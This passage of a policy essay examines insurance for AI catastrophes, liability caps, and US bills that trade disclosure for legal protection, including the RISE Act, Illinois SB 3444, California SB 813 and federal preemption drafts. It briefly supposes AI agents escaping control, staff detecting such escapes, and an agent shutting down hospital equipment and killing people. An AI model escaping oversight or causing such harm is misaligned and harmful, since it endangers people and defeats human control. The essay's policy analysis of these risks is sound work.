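Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think worries about insuring AI will prove "exaggerated or unwarranted". They expect a market to develop as it did for cyberattacks, where insurers also began with exclusions and later sold separate policies. This seems likely for everyday AI mistakes, which will soon produce plenty of claims for insurers to learn from. But cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and most policies still exclude the worst disasters or set low limits for them.

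### Pricing a disaster that hasn't happened

Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but there are none for an AI system helping to start a pandemic. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines how insurers have coped with other rare disasters. Trout works for AIUC, so he has an interest in the answer, but his findings are mixed.

He concludes that insurers handle dangers they have thought about fairly well and those they haven't very badly. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and came through COVID-19 in reasonable shape. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income lost heavily. They hadn't foreseen long lockdowns, and some wrongly believed their policies excluded pandemics. Hardly any insurers had priced in an attack like that of 11 September 2001, and affordable terrorism cover disappeared afterwards until the government intervened.

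Insurers have thought about AI catastrophes and can study how one might happen, perhaps by estimating how often agents escape, how quickly staff notice and how much damage follows. Life insurers, by contrast, could also draw on records of real epidemics. Nuclear insurance looks like a better comparison, and Trout counts it as a success. But there has been no accident near $500 million, so it is unclear whether its insurers judged the risk well or were lucky.

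Insurers charge more and offer less cover when they are unsure of a risk. Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that a few might offer a developer several hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for 6% to 10% of the limit each year. At that rate, $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year, compared with about $900,000 at the rate nuclear sites pay. He expects that insurers wouldn't offer much more than $500 million of cover without government pressure.

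So insurers can price the first part of the losses from a catastrophe without knowing how likely the catastrophe is. They probably can't yet tell which developers are safer either, which is a more serious weakness. If a company's premium stays the same after it improves its safeguards, the premium gives it no reason to improve them. Insurers can't examine some of the most capable models, because developers restrict access to them.

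Trout accepts that pricing each company's risk will be hard, but argues that a premium based on a crude measure, such as how widely a company deploys its models, would still discourage reckless expansion. Insurers can also require specific precautions without knowing exactly how much each one reduces the risk, as cyber insurers did with multi-factor authentication.

### Insurers as inspectors

American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts premiums according to what the inspectors find. An AI insurer could do the same, and could examine a developer's safety case. Unlike most regulators, the insurer would lose its own money if it accepted a bad argument.

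Yet an insurer's losses stop at the policy limit, so one that has promised $2 billion loses the same amount in a $5 billion disaster as in a $5 trillion one. Trout thinks this matters little, because the precautions against very large disasters are probably much the same whatever their exact size. That may be true of securing a test environment, but it is less convincing when a company has to choose between two releases, one of which could do far more damage than the other.

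The record of cyber insurance is a reason to doubt that insurers would make AI safer. In a 2025 study that CSIS discusses, the law and policy scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded that cyber insurers had mostly failed to improve security. The insurers competed on price, checked their customers superficially, and often reimbursed ransoms, which arguably helped to finance more attacks. CSIS replies that those insurers lacked shared data on incidents and reliable ways to inspect their customers, and wants governments to help build both for AI.

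Trout proposes requiring only a few frontier developers to carry insurance, covering only catastrophes, with at least about $2 billion of cover each. Companies couldn't meet the requirement with a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because a captive has little reason to challenge its parent. The developers could form a mutual, and if they didn't, the government could force insurers to create a joint pool. A broad requirement with limits of around $100 million would do much less, because insurers would spread their attention over many small customers and exclude catastrophes from their policies.

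Whether liability is strict or based on negligence also matters. Under negligence, a court often compares a company with the rest of its industry, so a single insurer covering every developer could save money by keeping the industry's standards low. Strict liability removes that incentive. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, had already proposed strict but limited liability for developers, covering events that "easily could have caused" a catastrophe as well as those that did. He described it as an addition to regulation, not a substitute.

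### Caps, taxpayers and antitrust

Critics call the Price-Anderson cap a subsidy because nuclear companies don't have to pay or insure against the full cost of the worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, has cost more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar American accident would be capped at $47.8 billion, counting the second layer once for each reactor. Victims or taxpayers would bear any damage above the cap.

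Supporters answer that victims get reliable compensation, probably sooner than through ordinary lawsuits. The cap may also cost victims less than it seems. If a utility has only $5 billion, victims can collect at most $5 billion from it under unlimited liability, but up to $16.3 billion under the nuclear scheme. This argument doesn't apply to a very rich AI company. If a developer could pay $200 billion, a $16 billion cap would reduce what its victims could recover and weaken its reason to be careful. A law could avoid this by making insurance and shared payments compulsory without limiting what the responsible company owes.

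Pooling can also make companies less careful if it starts too early. In the example, suppose the other companies began paying once the damage passed $20 billion, although Linden could afford $40 billion. Halving its risk would then save Linden only $10 million a year, half as much as before. Friedman would generally make the responsible company exhaust its own money first. He allows exceptions, for instance if bankruptcy would interrupt important safety work, and suggests the company might then have to repay the others over time. The exceptions would need to be rare, since every large developer could claim to be doing important safety work.

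An industry pool for AI would have far fewer members than the nuclear one, so ten developers would each have to contribute $1.5 billion to match the nuclear pool's $15 billion. CSIS describes an industry proposal for about $500 million of private insurance, then a pool in the low tens of billions, with the federal government behind both. CSIS wants Congress to prepare such a scheme but wait for better data before setting it up. That is sensible because a government promise to pay for the worst disasters would be another subsidy unless companies paid a realistic price for it.

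Lawmakers would also have to define the event that triggers payment. A nuclear accident starts at a reactor whose location is known, whereas a faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses in different countries. Tran expects disputes over what counts as an AI incident. The drug company Merck and its insurers fought for years over whether a 2017 cyberattack was an act of war, with about $1.4 billion at stake.

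Companies that watch one another for safety problems could also use that scrutiny to restrict competition. Rowan might object to Linden's next model because it is unsafe, or because it is better than Rowan's. Three companies that meet to discuss safety could agree to delay their releases and keep prices high, which antitrust law bans. Friedman thinks that genuine safety agreements would survive antitrust law, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt. Lawmakers could limit the exemption to sharing incident reports, safety tools and audit results, and exclude agreements about prices or release dates.

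A mutual would need similar limits. If every frontier developer had to carry insurance and only the mutual sold it, the established companies could keep a newcomer out by refusing to cover it, in effect licensing their own competitors. A public regulator could hear appeals against such refusals, but it would need enough expertise to judge whether the newcomer was safe.

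## Bills that trade disclosure for protection from lawsuits or state law

The Price-Anderson Act capped nuclear operators' liability in return for new duties, and lawmakers have proposed similar bargains for AI developers. Three bills would have protected developers from lawsuits if they published documents about their models or had a private body certify them. Congressional drafts from 2026 would instead exempt developers from some state laws in return for new federal duties. By early December 2026, only California's SB 813 had become law, after lawmakers removed the protection from lawsuits.

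### The RISE Act

The U.S. Congress's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025), which Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced that June, covers AI systems that doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals use in their work for clients. If such a system made an error, the developer would be immune from civil liability. To qualify, it would have to publish two documents before deployment:

- a model card, describing the training data sources, tests, performance, intended uses, limitations and safeguards;
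- a model specification, containing the instructions that shape the system's behaviour, including hidden prompts, any "constitution" used in training, and the guidance given to human raters.

The developer would also have to give professionals clear documentation of the system's known limitations and failures. It could redact the specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to give a written reason for each redaction.

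This is more than SB 53 requires. A law firm might learn from the hidden instructions, for example, that its research tool had been told to sound confident. But the model card only has to be as rigorous as those of "industry peers", so a company could publish very little if its peers did the same.

A developer would lose its immunity if it acted recklessly or committed wilful misconduct. It would have 30 days to update its documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new fault. Suppose it learned on 1 March that its system misread a common blood test. A patient harmed on 20 March would have no claim unless a court considered the delay reckless. A patient harmed on 10 April could sue if the documents were still out of date. She would have to show that the missing update caused the harm, perhaps by showing that her doctor would have read it and ordered a second test.

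In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), Lummis's office says the bill doesn't give developers blanket immunity, because they have to disclose their specifications and professionals remain responsible for their advice. This is partly reasonable, since a doctor can compare an AI system's answer with other evidence and usually has malpractice insurance. But she can't rerun the developer's tests, and if she has to check every answer from scratch, the system won't save her much time.

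PolicySoup's bill tracker page, *RISE Act of 2025* (2025), still showed the bill in committee in mid-2026. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January, and Lummis can't reintroduce it in the next one because she didn't run for re-election.

### A missed tumour

Suppose a company sells Teasel, a system that looks for tumours in lung scans. The company never tested Teasel on older scanners, which many hospitals still use, including Leon's. Teasel reports that Leon's scan is clear, and his radiologist agrees. Another doctor finds the tumour a year later, and the delay costs Leon $1.5 million in care and lost earnings.

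Under ordinary negligence law, Leon would have to prove that a careful developer would have tested older scanners and that the tests would have revealed the problem. If the radiologist should have seen the tumour herself, a jury could divide the blame between her and the developer. The figures in the table are based on an assumed two-thirds share for the developer.

Under the RISE Act, the company could truthfully publish that it had tested Teasel only on newer scanners. Failing to test it on older ones is probably careless rather than reckless, so the company would keep its immunity.

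| Who was careless | Who pays under negligence law | Who pays under the RISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer pays $1.5 million | Leon bears the whole loss |
| The developer and the radiologist | The developer pays $1 million and the radiologist $500,000 | The radiologist pays $500,000 or more, depending on state law, and Leon bears any remainder |
| The radiologist | The radiologist pays $1.5 million | The radiologist pays $1.5 million |
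| Nobody | Leon bears the whole loss | Leon bears the whole loss |

The bill changes the result only when the developer was careless. A careful developer would benefit from protection against legal costs and mistaken juries, but a careless one would benefit much more.

The disclosure could still help future patients. Leon's lawyer might argue that the radiologist should have read the model card and noticed that Teasel hadn't been tested on scanners like hers. Her insurer might then tell hospitals with old scanners to stop using Teasel, and the company would have to run the missing tests to win them back. That could work if hospitals read the documents and had another product to buy.

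### Illinois SB 3444

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, would protect developers from liability for much larger disasters. State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced it in February 2026. It would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations or with computing worth more than $100 million.

The bill defines a "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that, without meaningful human intervention, does something that would be a crime if a person did it. If the developer had published a safety protocol, followed it before release, and published a report on the model at release, it would be liable only if it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

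No official would have to accept the protocol. It must summarise the company's tests, danger thresholds, safeguards and security, but the company chooses all of these. It must state "whether and how" the company will use outside assessors, so a company could comply by saying it will use none. For each threshold, it need only illustrate the action the company "may take". The company can redact trade secrets and other proprietary information. It can skip the documents altogether if it reasonably foresees that a model will not differ in important ways from one it has already evaluated.

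As written, the bill also requires a company to follow its protocol only before release. The protocol must describe how the company will monitor for harm after release, but a company that stopped monitoring a month after release would apparently keep its protection unless a court found its conduct reckless.

A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements for general-purpose models, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for research and testing. The EU route is more demanding because companies have to explain to the AI Office why the remaining risks are acceptable, while the federal agency wouldn't have to find the model safe.

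Another clause treats compliance with a similar law in another state as compliance with the Illinois act. A company that obeyed California's SB 53, as it must anyway, could therefore argue that it qualified for the protection. Illinois would be giving up its residents' claims in return for documents that California already gets without offering such protection.

Under SB 3444's threshold, a developer could also owe less if its model killed more people. If an AI agent shut down hospital equipment and killed 99 people, their families could sue for negligence and might win close to $1 billion at $10 million per death. If it killed 100, the developer might owe nothing, so its lawyers could have reason to argue that the model killed more people than the families claimed. The ARCH Act instead makes the developer strictly liable at the same number of deaths.

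OpenAI supported the bill. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) described this as a shift from mostly resisting restrictive bills to backing one that critics consider unusually permissive. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May. It will lapse when the current session ends in January 2027 unless lawmakers act first.

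Within a week of that setback, the legislature passed a different bill, SB 315, which is similar to SB 53 but also requires large developers to hire outside auditors every year. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026). McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* reports that the audits start in 2028 and that private citizens can't sue under the law. SB 315 still subjects developers to more scrutiny than SB 3444 would have, apparently without giving them a liability shield in return.

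### How SB 813 lost its shield

California's SB 813 began as a proposal for private governance, in which the state lets private bodies write and apply safety standards. In State Senator Jerry McNerney's first version, the Attorney General would approve the bodies, which would certify AI models and applications. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, certification would be a complete defence to a lawsuit, except in cases of intentional misconduct. If the certifier withdrew its approval, the protection would end only for later injuries.

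The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) gives an example of how far the protection from lawsuits would go. A company buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and sends the cars out anyway. One kills a pedestrian, whose family can't sue the software developer or the car company. The main penalty is that the certifier might lose its licence. Companies would also have a reason not to look for problems, since knowing about one could make later harm appear intentional.

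Fathom, a nonprofit that hoped to become a certifier itself, sponsored both the bill and the CSIS paper on insurance. The bill's other listed supporters were 21 individuals. A group of academics and policy experts argued that independent bodies could update their standards faster than a government agency. That is an advantage because models change every few months.

The opponents objected for different reasons. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, an industry group, disliked the vague terms and the limited role for companies in setting standards. Consumer lawyers and children's advocates wanted victims to keep their legal claims. The committee worried that certifiers would lower their standards to compete for customers, and that the Attorney General wouldn't have the expertise to catch those that did.

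In April 2025 McNerney agreed to replace the complete defence with a "rebuttable presumption" that the developer of a certified system had taken due care, which a victim could overcome with evidence to the contrary. This would have added little protection, because a victim suing for negligence already has to provide evidence of carelessness, but it might have helped developers to end weak cases early.

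CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that later versions dropped the presumption too. The Senate approved the final bill 37–0, and Governor Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the law, which makes a recognised audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. The Consumer Attorneys of California had argued the previous year that courts could already treat certification this way.

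By then, several AI safety groups supported the bill and tech trade associations opposed it. The law gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for approving the private bodies, now called independent verification organisations. A company being assessed can pay its assessor, but the payment can't depend on the result. Assessment is voluntary, but the judiciary committee thought that gaining the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough incentive for companies to seek certification.

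### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. Four other members, two from each party, joined them. The draft would impose federal duties on large frontier developers and, for three years, override state laws about how companies develop AI models.

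The duties resemble SB 53's but are stricter. Developers would have to publish and follow plans for managing catastrophic risk and report incidents to federal and state regulators. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports penalties of up to $1 million a day. A 90-day violation could cost $90 million, compared with at most $1 million for a single violation of SB 53.

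Developers would also have to hire verification organisations to judge whether their plans reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would license these organisations. CAISI's authorised budget would rise from $15 million to $100 million a year, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. State attorneys general could enforce the federal rules and obtain the confidential reports.

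Unlike the three safe-harbour bills, the draft would preserve victims' ordinary claims. Trahan's office says it keeps common-law remedies, including product liability, and state laws governing models once they are in use. The main trade-off is the loss of state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, and people disagree about what that phrase means.

Trahan's office says the draft would preempt AB 2013, California's training-data law, and "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call notes that the draft doesn't distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thinks the effect would be much wider. Courts have usually considered a state law's effects as well as its wording, and the Supreme Court once struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it effectively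 regulated slaughterhouses. By the same reasoning, the draft could override a chatbot safety law if companies could comply only by changing how they trained their models.

The draft's definition of development, as quoted by Bullock, includes deciding before deployment whether a model meets safety thresholds, which is almost exactly the purpose of a safety case. States therefore probably couldn't require a safety case before release during those three years, and the draft could block much of what California's officials recommended in November. It might also block the ARCH Act, which classifies the development of frontier models as abnormally dangerous. The draft preserves common-law claims, but the ARCH Act would be a new statute.

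The federal replacement falls short of a safety-case regime. Bullock notes that CAISI could punish a developer for failing to hire a verifier or hand over records, but that it isn't clear what would happen if the verifier found the safeguards inadequate. He also criticises the whistleblower section, which protects employees who report violations of federal law but not those who report a serious danger that is legal. Trahan's office has suggested it might fix both problems.

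Groups from industry, civil society and labour opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Brad Carson, president of ARI, told Roll Call that the draft would turn a floor on state AI laws into a federal ceiling. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been sceptical of any strict requirements on companies. Bullock considers the draft's federal rules the best proposed so far but thinks the bill would do more harm than good unless its sponsors narrowed the preemption.

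### The Senate draft

A draft Senate bill would go further by letting the federal government block the release of AI models it judged unsafe. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report on talks over the draft between Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Companies could challenge a decision to block a model in federal court. The draft would also create a duty of care requiring companies to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and it would override state AI laws.

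Letting the government block a release comes close to a safety-case regime, but the government could bear the burden of proof. A developer may be able to release a model unless officials find a problem in time and can defend their decision in court. The senators were still arguing about how much power the government should have and who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to test their models with government experts.

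They had published no text by mid-September, and none appears to have become public by early December. It is therefore unknown whether victims could sue a company for breaching the duty of care, or how much state law would remain in force.

A bill can preempt state law without weakening developers' liability. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes another Senate draft, the Trump America AI Act, which Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March. The draft would override some state rules while letting people sue developers for negligence, strict liability or broken promises. It would also fine advanced developers at least $1 million a day for refusing to take part in mandatory federal evaluations.

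### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Obernolte and Trahan don't appear to have introduced their draft, so they would have to start again in a House run by Democrats. That may help Trahan, but her party is divided. House Democrats' AI commission complained that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Since releasing the draft, Trahan has also proposed the CLAIM Act to help people sue AI developers.

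In the Senate, Thune will no longer be majority leader and Cruz will no longer chair the committee. Senate Republicans could still block a bill, and President Trump could veto one. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the elections but thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight. Democrats now have less reason to accept broad preemption in return for modest duties, since they can write the first draft themselves.

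### Would protection make companies more open?

Supporters of trading disclosure for legal protection can point to California and Florida, which have both used OpenAI's own publications against it in their lawsuits. If Congress or a state promised that candid disclosures wouldn't lead to lawsuits, engineers might describe faults more plainly, and other companies could learn from those faults.

But the RISE Act and SB 3444 protect developers from much more than having their own disclosures used against them. Leon would lose his claim against Teasel's developer even if he could prove it with hospital records, without using the model card. A narrower rule could bar litigants from using certain safety reports as evidence but let them prove their case in other ways. Congress passed such a rule for hospitals in 2005. Staff can report mistakes to patient safety organisations in confidence, and patients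 can still use their medical records to sue over those mistakes.

That approach also has a drawback, because people harmed by AI may have no other evidence. A patient has medical records, but someone injured in a cyberattack may need the developer's internal reports to show which model was involved. Lawmakers could protect voluntary accounts of near misses but not logs, test results or anything the law already requires a company to keep.

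Offering legal protection in exchange for disclosure also looks less necessary now that OpenAI and Anthropic have backed Illinois's audit law. Companies may accept disclosure rules without immunity when they expect some regulation, particularly if they already do most of what the rules require. A smaller developer that hasn't published much might need a stronger incentive.

The company would be protected as soon as it published its documents, but nobody might discover that they were empty until after a disaster. Bullock gives xAI's brief, general safety plan as an example of how little can satisfy California's SB 53. A plan like that leaves victims no worse off than before under SB 53, but they could lose their claims because of it under SB 3444.

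### What one national rule would save

A single federal rule could spare companies from tracking 50 state legislatures. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists uniformity among the sponsors' main reasons for their draft. A single rule would help most where states require different designs, since a company can't easily train a separate model for each state.

The savings look small for catastrophic-risk plans. Bullock describes the transparency rules in California, New York and Illinois as substantially identical, so one document could cover most of them. A company might have to file three sets of forms and meet two kinds of deadline, which is inconvenient but cheap for a business with more than $500 million in revenue.

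Bullock's better argument for a national rule is that the federal government could oversee auditors and safety plans properly. Illinois requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards, but hardly any exist for AI. Companies hire their own auditors, so the most lenient auditor may win the most business. The Commerce Department could license auditors, set rules on conflicts of interest and require a minimum quality for safety plans. It has far more money and technical staff than any state agency, although Bullock doubts that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would make this a priority.

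None of this requires Congress to stop states from going further. Preemption may be needed to win Republican votes, and replacing three nearly identical laws with a stronger federal one would be good for the public. But it is much harder to judge the value of banning laws that nobody has written yet. Three years is a long time in AI, and the states that passed the first safety laws would have to wait until about 2030 to respond to new developments.

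### Publishing a plan or passing a review

A state could offer the same immunity only to developers whose safety case an outside reviewer had accepted. It could also limit the immunity to the use and setting that the safety case covers, and end it when the model became more capable than the case allowed for.

Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $5 billion disaster and could pay the damages in full. A $10 million precaution would halve that chance. Under negligence law, a court would probably find the developer careless for skipping such a cheap precaution. The table shows the developer's expected annual cost, including the precaution and damages but not paperwork.

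| Rule | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $50 million | $10 million |
| Immunity for publishing a plan | Nothing | $10 million |
| Immunity for an accepted safety case, if the reviewer insists on the precaution | $50 million, because it has no immunity | $10 million |
| Immunity for an accepted safety case, if the reviewer overlooks the precaution | Nothing | $10 million |

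A developer that cares only about money takes the precaution under negligence law but skips it if publishing a plan is enough to get immunity, unless skipping it would count as reckless. With a safety case, whether it takes the precaution depends on the reviewer. That is better than relying on the company's own plan, but a lot still depends on one decision, particularly while the science is young. SB 813's first version had the same weakness, and its certifiers would also have competed for business.

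American law on medical devices makes a similar distinction. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that patients generally can't bring state claims challenging the safety of a device that had gone through the Food and Drug Administration's full approval process. Each full review took the agency an average of 1,200 hours. Devices that went through a quicker review, which took about 20 hours, didn't get the same protection. The Court reasoned that full approval imposes federal safety requirements, but the result also makes some practical sense, since the public gets a serious review before it loses the right to sue. Patients still bear the losses when they are hurt by a device the agency approved by mistake.

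When lawsuits threatened the supply of childhood vaccines in the 1980s, Congress limited manufacturers' liability and created a fund, paid for by a tax on each dose, to compensate people injured by vaccines. They don't have to prove that anyone was careless. An AI law could combine an accepted safety case with a similar fund paid for by developers, although a catastrophe could drain it much faster than vaccine injuries drain the existing one. Neither the RISE Act nor SB 3444 would set aside money for people whose claims they would block.
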